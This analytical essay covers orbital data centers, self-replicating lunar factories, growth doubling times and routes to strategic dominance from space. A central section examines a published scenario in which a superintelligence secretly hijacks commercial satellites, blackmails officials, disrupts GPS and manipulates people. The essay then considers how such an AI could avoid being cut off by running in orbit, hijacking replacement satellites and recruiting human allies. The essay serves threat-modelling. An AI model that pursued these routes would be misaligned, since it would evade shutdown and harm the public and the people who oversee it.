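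Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of data center satellites, is still a plan. On November 25, 2026, the US government approved up to one million satellites for it, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*). The opponents' concerns included collisions and satellites that fail to come down. A week later, Nvidia announced a computer for Starmind (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). SpaceX's president has promised a first supercomputer in orbit in 2027. Musk said early in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to train AI within two years, or three at the latest (Formosa Deportiva, *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*). The deadline for the first satellite is November 2033 (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data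 center constellation*).

Heat is the main physical obstacle. A computer in a vacuum can't use air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate it from panels:

heat shed per square meter = 2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The factor of 2 is for the two sides of the panel, 0.9 is typical of a good radiating surface, and the temperature is in kelvins. At 27 °C (300 K), a square meter of panel radiates about 830 watts, so one megawatt of computing needs about 1,200 m², the same area that Saxena cites. The heat radiated rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at 77 °C the panel needs to be only about 650 m². Panels also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth, so the real areas are somewhat larger.

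Each Starmind satellite would span 70 to 75 meters, use up to 250 kilowatts and have a 110 m² radiator, according to Szondy. To shed 250 kilowatts continuously, that radiator would have to run at about 113 °C, hotter than most chips tolerate, but the satellite will presumably draw that much power only briefly. So cooling makes orbital computing bulky but not impossible.

Cost is harder to judge. At an optimistic 10 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of satellites, equivalent to a large data center campus on the ground, would weigh 10,000 tons and cost $15 billion to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. The Georgia reactors, which were unusually expensive, cost about $17 billion per gigawatt and can run for 60 years. If the satellites last five years, as Starlinks do, launch prices would have to fall by about 90% for 60 years of launches to cost about as much as the reactors, which Starship might achieve.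 The short life of a satellite is less of a handicap because operators on the ground also have to replace their chips every few years.

The number of satellites is harder to reach. To maintain a million satellites that each last five years, SpaceX would have to launch about 550 a day, compared with eight Starlinks a day in 2025. Large orbital data centers are therefore not yet feasible, and Musk's date looks much too early. Small onboard computers that analyze satellite images are already useful, as the test on YAM-9 suggested. Saxena quotes an executive who expects defense agencies to be among the first customers.

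Orbital data centers would not make their owner independent of Earth either. Their chips would be made on Earth and launched from there, and electrons trapped in Earth's magnetic field after a nuclear burst in low orbit could ruin them, as they could any other satellite.

### A lunar industry grown from eight tons

Factories on the Moon exist only as proposals. In February 2026 Musk proposed one that would build AI satellites and use an electromagnetic launcher to send them into space. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, but in a laboratory on Earth.

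Four NASA researchers modeled how such an industry might grow from a small set of machines (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*). The model first appeared in 2013. In their model, the first set of machines weighs 7.7 tons. Five small excavators dig up lunar soil and ice. Two chemical plants and a refinery turn these into gases, plastics and metals, another machine makes solar cells, and eight 3D printers make parts. Three humanoid robots, steered from Earth, assemble the parts.

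These machines can't copy themselves, so they build a cruder second generation, which weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work because only poor alloys are available. Later generations make better materials, and by the fourth the extra weight is gone. Electronics take the longest to produce entirely on the Moon, with 90% made there in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth.

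| | Printers at half speed | Printers at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass landed from Earth | 12 tons | 41 tons |
| Mass of the industry at the end | 156 tons | up to 40,000 tons |
| Humanoid robots at the end | 60 | up to 100,000 |

A generation lasts two years in both cases, so six take about 12 years. In their summary, Metzger and colleagues allow about 20 years for the smaller version. The fifth generation would also build six spacecraft to carry 72 tons of machines to the asteroid belt, where there is far more material. The researchers call their assessment very rough and mean it to start a discussion.

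These estimates also make the factory look cheaper than it would be. Each ton landed near a lunar pole requires about four tons in low Earth orbit, so the 12-ton version needs 48 tons there, which would cost only $72 million to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. But the estimates leave out the cost of developing the machines and paying people to steer them. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) recommends a crewed lunar outpost nearby, and puts the cost of the outpost and the development of the machines at a little under 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the space station's partner nations.

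### Doubling time

An industry that builds more of itself grows as

capacity = starting capacity × 2^(time / doubling time)

Ten doublings multiply the starting mass by 1,024. In the full-speed case, the 41 tons landed grow to 40,000 tons, nearly a thousand times as much, with each doubling taking a little over a year.

| Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
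| 6 months | 5 years | about a trillionfold |
| 1 year | 10 years | about a millionfold |
| 2 years | 20 years | about a thousandfold |
| 5 years | 50 years | 16-fold |
| 10 years | 100 years | 4-fold |

Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry's energy use triples every year from the fifth generation on, so it doubles in under eight months. On that assumption, the industry would use more energy than the United States within about 11 years. A modest change in the doubling time would make such a forecast wrong by a factor of thousands.

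The doubling time depends heavily on the printers. Together they make 4 kg of parts an hour, and near the poles they can run about 70% of the time, so they produce 24.5 tons a year. That is enough for a second set of machines in under four months, or nine months if crude alloys make the machines 2.5 times heavier. But the model assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kg an hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the commercial speed, Metzger and colleagues found, a generation could take as long as ten years. They expected casting parts in molds to be much faster.

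Breakdowns slow growth as well:

doubling time = 0.69 / (yearly growth rate − yearly loss rate)

An industry that would double every year without breakdowns has a continuous growth rate of 69% a year. If 35% of its machines wear out each year, it doubles every two years instead, and if 69% wear out, it stops growing. In the model, most machines are retired after one generation, which accounts for some of this wear. No one has run a refinery on the Moon, so it is unknown how long one would last in the abrasive dust.

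### What still has to come from Earth

Electronics make up about 5% of the first set's mass. At the same share, 40,000 tons of machines would contain 2,000 tons of electronics. Sending those electronics from Earth would require lifting 8,000 tons to low orbit, about four times the mass of all payloads launched in 2024. If factories on the Moon made 99% of the electronics, only 20 tons would need to come from Earth.

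That last step is very hard. The most advanced machines for printing chips weigh over 150 tons each, about twenty times as much as the whole seed, and rely on thousands of specialized suppliers. Metzger and colleagues plan to start with simpler chips, which would be good enough for excavators and printers but not for a competitive AI data center.

Refining is less uncertain because the Moon has plenty of metals, although they are bound to oxygen and must be separated from it. The model's refinery uses about 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of metal and gets extra heat from mirrors that concentrate sunlight. Aluminum smelters on Earth use about 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. If the lunar refinery needed that much electricity, the whole set would need about 50% more power, which the model's large surplus of solar cells could supply.

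Only a few high places near the Moon's poles get sunlight most of the time. Elsewhere, night lasts two weeks, and the industry could work about 40% of the time. In the model, cutting operating time from 70% to 40% reduces the industry's final size by more than a factor of ten. A growing industry would eventually fill the good sites and have to store power, use nuclear reactors or move elsewhere. Its furnaces and computers would also need radiators, which work poorly beside ground that reaches about 120 °C at midday near the equator.

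### What AI would make easier

AI would help most with labor. Steering 100,000 robots from Earth around the clock would take about 420,000 operators working 40 hours a week. Autonomous robots would need few or none. They could also repair a broken excavator without waiting for contact with Earth, which would lower the loss rate in the formula above.

Metzger and colleagues expected robots to learn simple tasks by trial and error by about 2030, but not to reason abstractly until about 2050. AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models can already plan a rover's route, while ASTRA's robot needed people to check its work as it joined a few tubes. For a lunar factory, reliable manipulation will probably be harder to achieve than reasoning.

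A very capable AI might also design faster printers, or a chip factory with far fewer machines. This would shorten the doubling time more than better robots alone. Each design would still need testing in real dust and vacuum, and a failed furnace might delay the work by months.

AI would not change how much heat a radiator sheds at a given temperature, how long the lunar night lasts, or the minimum energy needed to separate aluminum from oxygen. The first machines would still have to come from Earth. Until the factories could make their own chips, a rival could slow their growth by attacking launch sites on Earth.

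### Spare satellites and weapons

Equipment for repairing and building satellites can also be used in war. Udinmwen (2026), in *US launches robotic satellite mechanic with dual-use technology*, notes that Northrop Grumman's robotic arms could one day be used to attack satellites. *China's Shijian-21 and Shijian-25 satellites separated after alleged refueling tests* makes the same point about docking in GEO. An arm that can attach a pod to a satellite can presumably also bend its antenna, although a working satellite might move away and its owner would probably see the servicer coming.

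A lunar factory would be most useful for replacing satellites after an enemy had destroyed its owner's launch sites on Earth. This requires much less than a self-expanding industry does. If electronics make up 5% of a satellite's mass, a thousand one-ton satellites need 50 tons of them, which the owner could stockpile on the Moon before the war. It could then replace its losses for years without making chips there. Replacements would take about three days to arrive, plus the time to spread out into their orbits.

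The same factory could build weapons. The 300 interceptors in the earlier launch blockade example weigh about 260 tons, so an industry making 1,000 tons of spacecraft a year could build them in about three months. That would shorten the period when a blockade has large gaps and a rival can most easily break it. The factory could also throw heavy objects at the Earth. They would reach the atmosphere at about 11 km/s, with about 14 times the energy of the same weight of TNT, but they would take days to arrive, while missiles launched from the ground can reach their targets in half an hour.

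The Outer Space Treaty bans military bases on the Moon and opens installations there to visitors from other member states that offer the same access and give reasonable notice. It has no such access rule for factories in orbit. Even on the Moon, inspectors would find printers, metal and crates of electronics that could be used to make either communications satellites or interceptors after the inspection.

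## A scenario in which an AI holds only satellites

The actors considered so far had other assets besides satellites, such as missiles, launch pads or an army. In a scenario published in 2026, a superintelligence, or a small group using one, has none of these, but has secretly taken control of several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators. It also has no robots, factories, land or troops. It can persuade and manipulate people far better than any human can, but it can otherwise use the internet only for simple jobs that take a competent person less than ten minutes, such as sending a message or placing a trade.

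The scenario's author distinguishes three levels of power. Disruption means temporary chaos, coercion means lasting leverage over somebody's decisions, and control means a durable ability to set policy and enforce it. The attacker has three means of reaching them:

| Means | Disruption | Coercion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and timing | Grounded flights, failing phone networks | Offers to stop in return for concessions | Brief influence on market prices |
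| Communications | Blackouts and false broadcasts | Cutting off chosen regions | Brief control of news in a few regions |
| Surveillance | Leaks that inflame a conflict | Blackmail of officials | Profits from trading |

The author concludes that disruption would be easy, coercion possible within limits, and control only temporary and local.

### Whether an AI could hijack hundreds of satellites

The best-known attack on a satellite network targeted equipment on the ground. In 2022 hackers got into the ground network that managed Viasat's KA-SAT internet service and sent destructive software to tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Satellite communications cybersecurity*. The attack also disrupted thousands of wind turbines, but it did not touch the satellites. An intruder who controls an operator's ground network may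 not have to break into its satellites one by one, which makes hijacking hundreds of them more plausible.

Hackers often target the space sector. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations against it in 2025. Experts cited by Bernstein (2026), in *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say*, said attacks had increased by 400%, to five times the earlier number. These figures don't show how many attackers reached a spacecraft, because the space sector also includes ordinary offices and websites.

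Several specialists interviewed for Pultarova's *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse* knew of no AI-enabled attack on a space system so far. But they said that language models help hackers find known weaknesses faster and let people with no background in the industry understand how spacecraft work. Kristjan Keskküla of CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity training center, thought an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit in as little as two years. He added that many older satellites still in use have no protection against hacking.

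Defenders also use AI. Viasat's network is now checked with Argo, an AI-assisted tool meant to prove the network's resilience, according to Associated Press' *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026). But operators can't open a suspect satellite in orbit or replace its chips. Brookings expects AI to worsen cybersecurity and market concentration in the space sector. These problems are connected because a flaw in one supplier's component can expose many operators.

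It seems plausible that an AI could take over one poorly protected satellite operator within a few years. The scenario simply assumes that it takes over 10 to 15 without anyone noticing, which would go far beyond any known attack.

Keskküla worries most about hijackers who crash one satellite into another. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a hijacker can predict the two satellites' relative position with a typical error of 50 meters in each direction, and they collide if they pass within 5 meters:

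chance of a hit = 1 − e^(−5² / (2 × 50²))

This gives about a 0.5% chance of a collision per attempt, so the hijacker would need around 140 attempts for an even chance of causing one. With a thousand satellites, that might take less than a day, unless the targets dodged. The debris would also threaten the hijacker's own satellites, which are all it has in this scenario.

### What losing GPS would cost

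According to the scenario, a complete GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the $9.6 billion a day that COVID-19 cost. The country got through the pandemic, so it could presumably absorb an outage too.

The $1 billion figure comes from a 2019 study for NIST, the US standards institute, which combined economic modeling with the views of nearly 200 experts. *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS* says that the Office of Space Commerce and a government committee on satellite navigation asked for the outage analysis. The analysis covers a 30-day outage and assumes that other countries' navigation satellites fail too, GPS World reports. The estimated loss ranges from $16 billion to $45 billion, or about $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a day. The high end applies to the spring planting season, when farmers use GPS to guide their machinery. The cost also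 depends on how fast industries can return to older methods, according to *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* by RTI International, the research institute that did the study.

The COVID-19 figure appears to come from a University of Southern California estimate of $14 trillion for 2020 through 2023, or $9.6 billion a day. The first months were worse than this four-year average.

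The estimate that losing GPS would cost the United States $1 billion a day looks low beside a British one. The UK government put the loss from seven days without satellite navigation at £7.64 billion, or about £1.1 billion a day. That is around 15% of Britain's daily output, while $1 billion was less than 2% of America's in 2019. A 15% loss would cost the United States nearly $9 billion a day, close to the pandemic average. The British estimate covers only the first week, when people have had the least time to adapt, and the two studies may count different losses. Still, the comparison with COVID-19 is much less reassuring than the author suggests.

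The attacker in this scenario probably couldn't cause a complete GPS outage. The US Space Force operates GPS, and the scenario excludes military satellites because they seem too well protected. The attacker would have to use hijacked commercial satellites to drown out or imitate GPS signals. A signal sent from 550 km reaches the ground about 1,300 times stronger than the same signal sent from a GPS satellite at 20,000 km. But most commercial satellites transmit at very different frequencies, and new software can't make an antenna and amplifier work far outside the range they were built for. Low satellites also pass over quickly, so interfering with one airport all day would take many suitable satellites.

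### How long the backups last

Phone networks are probably the most exposed service. In many of them, neighboring base stations have to agree on the time to within 1 to 3 microseconds, and they get that time from GPS. If the signal disappears, a station with a good clock can carry on alone for a while. The standards institute's figures for two kinds of atomic clock are the source of the scenario's claim that backups hold for days or months:

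| Clock | Time without GPS | Error by then |
|---|---|---|
| Rubidium | about 73 hours | 1 microsecond |
| Cesium | about 8 months | 0.3 microseconds |

The cesium clock drifts by only 1.2 billionths of a second a day. The rubidium clock would be off by 3 microseconds after roughly five to nine days, depending on how its drift builds up. Many base stations have no such clock, and the institute expected a long, widespread outage to have a "staggering" effect on mobile networks. Stock exchanges and large banks keep atomic clocks, but nobody seems to know how many cash machines and card terminals have a backup.

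False GPS signals are more dangerous than missing ones, because a receiver may accept the wrong time or position without raising an alarm. Jamming and false signals already affect more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly as a side effect of wars. The United States is keeping 589 older radio beacons so that a plane over the mainland is always within 185 km of an airport where it can land without GPS. If false timestamps caused a stock market crash, American exchanges would automatically halt trading after a 7% fall, as they did four times in March 2020.

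### Communications and surveillance

The author expects attacks on communications to have little effect, because satellites carry less than 5% of the world's traffic. This figure probably comes from the common estimate that undersea cables carry over 95% of international data. It measures volume, which is a poor guide to importance, since an order to a warship uses far less data than a film. Ships, aircraft and soldiers at the front often have no cable to fall back on. *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that a Starlink disruption in late 2026 left Ukrainian forces without a connection, and that security chiefs from the space industry called for clearer terms of service and sovereign control.

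Hackers have hijacked broadcasts before, once replacing Ukrainian television programs with a military parade in Moscow. An attacker could do the most harm this way in sub-Saharan Africa and the Pacific islands, where most television comes directly from satellites and there are few undersea cables. Europe, North America and East Asia have many alternatives to satellites, so the attacker would have the most leverage over countries with less power to hand over. It could also block messages between banks or military units that rely on satellites, but it could not easily forge them, because cryptographic checks would expose a fake.

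The attacker could keep up surveillance for longer, since it can look at pictures without interrupting anyone's service. Commercial operators have about 400 to 600 imaging satellites, which would give the attacker a daylight picture of most places every six hours or so. At the best commercial resolution of 30 cm, a car covers about 90 pixels and a face less than one. The attacker might notice that an official's car keeps stopping at an undeclared villa, but it would need other records to know who was inside.

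Trading on satellite pictures seems more promising than using them for blackmail. Investors already count cars in parking lots to predict a retailer's earnings, and a superintelligence could make similar predictions from pictures of ports, harvests and factories worldwide. It could then use the profits to pay people for work it can't do itself.

### Why the attacker's position weakens

The scenario has three phases. First the attacker watches, trades and collects secrets. It then leaks pictures to journalists, tries to sway elections, and might give one side in a war the locations of the other's forces. If this fails, it openly attacks aviation, markets and communications.

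The author thinks the open attack would fail and that the attacker would do better to stay in the second phase. Governments may not believe its threats until it carries one out, but an open attack reveals which satellites it controls. Operators can then shut down or repair the ground stations that command those satellites. After the 2022 cyberattack on Viasat, customers took days to switch to backup systems. Several countries could also shoot satellites down. Meanwhile, airlines return to radio beacons, phone companies install clocks and data traffic moves to cables. The attacker's position can only get worse because it can't replace anything it loses.

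Shooting satellites down is the weakest part of this argument. At the earlier figure of $25 million per kill, destroying 500 satellites would cost $12.5 billion and take about 625 interceptors, probably more than any country has. Cutting the satellites off from the ground would be much cheaper. Cutting them off should also work against the AI itself, because today's satellites have far too little computing power to run a superintelligence. The AI would have to run in data centers on Earth and send its commands through somebody's antennas.

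The claim that its position can only get worse also overlooks the possibility of hijacking more satellites. Suppose the attacker starts with 1,000 and operators recover 20% of those it holds each day. It has about 210 left after a week and one after a month. If it also hijacks 50 more every day, the number settles at

new hijackings per day / share recovered per day = 50 / 0.2 = 250

The attacker could then hold 250 satellites indefinitely without building any. To do so, it would need a steady supply of new flaws, or one flaw that operators couldn't fix, even though the operators would be on alert and presumably using AI to search for flaws themselves. The author's conclusion therefore depends less on who can build satellites than on who finds and fixes flaws faster.

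### Changing the assumptions

Adding military satellites would make the attack far more destructive. If the attacker controlled GPS itself, it could cause the complete outage on which the $1 billion estimate is based. If it controlled missile-warning satellites, it could blind a nuclear power or show it a false attack, and perhaps start a nuclear war. But such a war would not give the attacker control of anything and would probably destroy the data centers the AI runs on.

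Replacement satellites would be of limited help to the AI. They would also need commands from the ground, so operators or governments could cut them off in the same way. Until there are factories in space, building and launching them would also require people and sites on Earth, which the AI lacks in this scenario.

The AI would be harder to cut off if it could run in orbit. Leicht notes in *escape velocity* that people who discuss stopping a runaway AI usually imagine sending troops to its data centers or cutting their power, and that by 2031 Earth might no longer be the best place to build data centers. A constellation of thousands of computing satellites with laser links does not exist yet, but it would not need a ground station to keep the AI running, and it would be as hard to shoot down as Starlink. The AI might then last for years instead of weeks, but its position would still decline,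 because the satellites would wear out after about five years and governments could refuse to launch more.

Allies on the ground would change the result most, because recovery depends on people noticing the intrusion, shutting down the ground station, paying for the backup clocks and ordering the repairs. A manager at a satellite company or a minister with something to hide could delay these steps. If such help cut the share of hijacked satellites recovered each day from 20% to 2%, the same 50 hijackings a day would let the AI hold 2,500 satellites instead of 250. Allies could also protect the AI's data centers and launch replacement satellites, and a government ally would bring an army and industry.

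The hardest assumption to believe is that the AI has no people working for it on Earth. The scenario gives it superhuman powers of persuasion, a brokerage account and the ability to write to anyone. Many people would do a well-paid job for an employer they had never met, and they need not know that it was an AI. The author restricted the AI to satellites to find out what they could achieve alone, and expects them to matter more as an addition to other kinds of power.

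## From control of space to a decisive advantage on Earth

An AI that held only satellites could cause a lot of disruption but would control very little. A state that controlled orbit and also had an army and a large economy would be much better placed, and it might reach a decisive strategic advantage. On the military route, it would use orbital supremacy to disarm its rivals or force them to obey. On the growth route, it would leave them alone and use energy and materials from space to outgrow them, until it was so rich that they could no longer resist.

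### What the military route requires

An actor that already controls orbit still has to neutralize retaliation, hold its position and make people on the ground obey.

Retaliation is the most immediate obstacle. Satellites would probably miss some of a large nuclear power's mobile missiles and nearly all of its submarines at sea, so anyone who threatened such a country would risk losing cities.

Even if the actor could disarm everyone once, it would have to stay ahead for as long as it wanted to rule. Its satellites would wear out every few years, and its rivals would keep looking for a way to break its control. If they have a 5% chance of succeeding each year, the actor has about a 36% chance of still being in control after 20 years. If their chance is 1% a year, the actor's chance is about 82% after 20 years and 37% after a century.

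Weapons in orbit can destroy a ministry, but they can't collect taxes or run a police force. A common military rule of thumb is that keeping order in a hostile population takes 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, China's 1.4 billion people would require 28 million, more than twenty times the number of Americans on active duty. Robots could make up the shortfall, but the actor's victory would then depend on the robots at least as much as on control of orbit.

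Rulers have sometimes managed with far fewer people. Around 1900 Britain held India, which had nearly 300 million inhabitants, with fewer than 250,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, because local princes and officials did much of the governing. An actor in orbit might also demand very little. It could see from above whether anyone was breaking a ban on launching rockets or building large power plants, since both are big and outdoors, and a few such bans might be enough to keep its rivals weak. It would have much more trouble enforcing a ban on secret laboratories.

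### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It also had the world's largest economy and navy. If a unique weapon were enough for dominance, the Soviet Union should have given way in its main disputes with the United States.

The Soviet Union mostly did not give way to the United States while only the Americans had nuclear weapons. In 1946 it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June it blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these planes could not carry nuclear bombs, and supplied the city by air until the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949.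 The monopoly may have had some effect. Stalin did not have the transport planes shot down, and in 1946 he had pulled his troops out of northern Iran under American pressure. Historians disagree about how much of this caution came from fear of the bomb.

The effect was weak partly because the United States had few bombs: 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate without nuclear weapons. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, so it had too few troops to occupy a defeated country. The monopoly also ended earlier than American intelligence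 expected. In July 1949 it still thought that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States never tried to rule the world with its bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons, and nobody knows what such a threat would have achieved. The American stockpile was also growing fast, reaching about 170 bombs by mid-1949. A very capable AI might build its weapons faster and hesitate less. But unlike the United States in 1945, it would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons.

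### Deudney's warning

The political scientist Daniel Deudney worries about what would happen if the military route succeeded. In *Dark skies*, Deudney (2020) treats orbit as part of the Earth and thinks that space activity so far has mainly made nuclear catastrophe more likely. *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021) compares his views with Everett Dolman's plan for a benign American blockade of orbit. By McKenna's account, Deudney expects weapons in space to produce a world hierarchy that tends toward totalitarian oppression, and new means of surveillance would make that oppression more extensive than any before it. Deudney believes that rule of the planet by a single dominant state would be catastrophic.

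A tyranny that controlled the whole planet might last much longer than past tyrannies, because it would have no foreign enemies and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

McKenna is less worried. He is inclined to agree with Dolman that even an American empire based in space would spread democratic values, because the US Constitution divides power and allows errors to be corrected. He also reports Havercroft and Duvall's objection in *Critical Astropolitics* that most of the world's people would have no say in the government that dominated them. This objection seems right, because the Constitution's checks mainly protect people who can vote in American elections or sue in American courts.

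Satellites would provide only part of the surveillance that Deudney fears. Commercial satellites can't make out faces, and a world government would learn far more about its subjects from their phones, payments and street cameras. Satellites would help it watch for armies, rockets and construction sites, which matters more for preventing a state from rebelling than for controlling individuals.

Deudney doubts that an attempt to take control would go smoothly. According to McKenna, he calls an orbiting net of missile interceptors "starkly utopian" and expects rivals to disrupt it or deploy their own.

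### Bowen's reply to the high-ground idea

Bleddyn Bowen, a British scholar of space warfare, disputes that control of orbit would bring control of the ground. His book *War in Space* (2020) sets out seven propositions, which *7 Principles of Space Warfare* (Bowen, 2022) summarizes. One is that command of space does not amount to command of Earth. Satellites are mostly infrastructure that helps armies, navies and air forces but does not win wars for them.

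Bowen objects to calling space the "ultimate high ground", as military writers often do, because even real high ground guarantees nothing. In 1870 French troops held excellent positions, but the Prussians encircled them. He prefers to compare orbit with a coastline. Guns on land can reach ships near the shore, and an army can capture the port instead of fighting the fleet. Similarly, an enemy can bombard a satellite's ground station instead of attacking the satellite. He adds that American, British, Israeli and Russian forces have all suffered setbacks this century while their use of space was secure.

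The Iran war fits his argument well. The United States could use its satellites throughout and still had no settlement months later. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book notes a parallel in naval history, where even a navy that ruled the seas could not decide the fate of land powers on its own.

Bowen and Deudney disagree less than they seem to. Bowen is mostly concerned with whether control of orbit would win a war, and Deudney with what the winner would do. In a review of Deudney's book, Bowen finds tyranny in space settlements "all too plausible", because whoever runs one controls its air and water. He even accepts that expansion across the solar system might bring totalitarian rule to Earth. But he thinks Deudney is too pessimistic about human extinction and undervalues satellites, which can make nuclear war less likely by verifying treaties and warning of missile launches.

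Wavell Room (2020), a British military website, quotes Bowen as saying that his claim about command of the Earth holds "as long as human life clings to the landmasses of Earth" and civilization draws its resources from there. The growth route would remove the second condition.

### Three stages of competition

JordanStone, a space governance researcher who publishes under that name, gives the most detailed version of the growth route. He divides the competition for humanity's long-term future into three stages and gives rough odds that each will decide the outcome.

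| Stage | What the winner controls | How | Chance that it decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Earth's resources | The most powerful AI, or machines that copy themselves | about 70% |
| 2 | The Sun's energy | A swarm of solar panels around the Sun | about 30% |
| 3 | The galaxy | Spacecraft that settle other stars | close to zero |

The competition moves to the next stage only if nobody wins the previous one. The third stage hardly matters in this model, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving for the stars.

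The solar-power swarm, or Dyson swarm, would be separate panels in orbit around the Sun. A company would mine an asteroid, make panels from the material, and use their electricity to mine more. In the author's illustration, AI transforms robotics in 2030, one or two firms come to dominate asteroid mining, and one of them starts this loop with a lead of about five years.

The idea builds on Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), to take Mercury apart and build such a swarm from it. By Stone's account, mining takes 31 years, and 99% of the material comes out in the last four. The total extracted therefore grows a hundredfold in those four years, doubling about every seven months.

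This makes catching up expensive. Stone calculates that after four years the first company has 80 times the panel area it started with, so a rival that begins then must invest 80 times as much as the first company did to match it. If the first company spent $500 million, the rival needs $40 billion. A rival that begins after five years must invest 150 times as much.

An eightyfold increase in four years means a doubling every 7.6 months. At that rate the multiple would reach about 240 after the fifth year, so these figures imply that growth in the model slows down. The $40 billion is less than a quarter of Golden Dome's official price, so the United States or China could afford it, but building and launching that much hardware in time would be harder. The rival could instead spend $500 million and stay four years behind. It would eventually catch up if the leader ran out of sunlight or material,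 unless the leader used its temporary superiority to stop it.

### Checking the energy and the asteroids

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. The share that reaches the Earth is

(Earth's radius / (2 × distance to the Sun))²

or about one part in 2.2 billion, which comes to 174,000 terawatts (trillion watts). People use about 18 terawatts.

Stone claims that even 0.1% of a full swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. A swarm of that size would catch 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is about 21 billion times what people use and 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the panels turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would produce about 4 billion times what people use. Stone's figure matches none of these ratios, but any of them would give the swarm's owner an enormous amount of energy.

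The supply of material is a more serious problem. Stone thinks the asteroids hold more than enough for a full swarm of panels about a millimeter thick. A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ m². Covering it with a millimeter of silicon would take about 270 times the mass of the asteroid belt, and covering even 0.1% of the sphere would take over a quarter of the belt. The builders would need foil a few thousandths of a millimeter thick, or would have to build closer to the Sun.

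Moving panels closer to the Sun saves a lot of material, because the area to cover shrinks with the square of the distance. It also lets one builder put its panels in front of another's and take the light. Stone expects a race inward for this reason, but heat would limit it. At a tenth of the Earth's distance, a flat panel that absorbed all the light and radiated from both sides would reach about 770 °C, far too hot for ordinary solar cells.

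JordanStone expected a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, but when a reader asked why, he conceded that the range "comes out of nowhere". He had based it mainly on his own unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and asked readers to treat it as a subjective opinion. He suggested that a scarce input, such as material for onboard computers, might limit growth more than the panels do. Computer chips were also the hardest part of the lunar factory to make in space.

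### What a head start is worth

If two actors start from the same size and grow at the same rate, the earlier one is ahead by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time)

The value of a lead therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 256 times |
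| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times | beyond the Sun's output |
| 1 week | 8,192 times | beyond the Sun's output | beyond the Sun's output |

In the entries without a number, growth reaches a physical limit. Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's entire output takes about 44 doublings, so an economy that doubled every week would have to stop or slow down within a year.

If self-copying factories let wealth double every year, a one-year lead makes the leader twice as rich as its rival, which is useful but far from enough to dominate; if wealth doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 4,096 times as rich. Nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself, so both doubling times are guesses.

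### Whether rivals would wait or fail to notice

A long head start may be unlikely because it would be so valuable. A government that knew its economy could double every month would not let a rival start a year earlier, so if several countries had the necessary machines, they would presumably all start at once. This argument holds only if they get the machines at about the same time, since a country whose AI is a year behind might be unable to start.

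Secrecy could also produce a gap. Stone suggests that a company could pose as an ordinary asteroid miner, keep its thin panels edge-on to Earth, or work on the far side of the Sun. He gives secrecy only about a 20% chance of working, and even then he doesn't expect it to last long.

Even that seems generous. A panel has to face the Sun to generate power, so it can't also keep its edge toward the Earth as the two move along different orbits. A telescope on a spacecraft elsewhere in the solar system could look behind the Sun. The project would also need years of research, testing and launches on Earth before the first panel was in place. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that if one country started to accelerate in AI, spying and hacking would make it very hard to hide this from its competitor.

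However, governments might not act in time even if the swarm were detected. Astronomers might see mining equipment around an asteroid, and governments might spend two years arguing over what it was for. In that time, a swarm that doubled every seven months would grow about tenfold.

### Whether growth on Earth would decide matters first

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that the second stage adds much. He told Jordan Stone that Earth has room for so much growth that one actor might gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space. Stone replied that he was open to the idea that the second stage might not matter very much.

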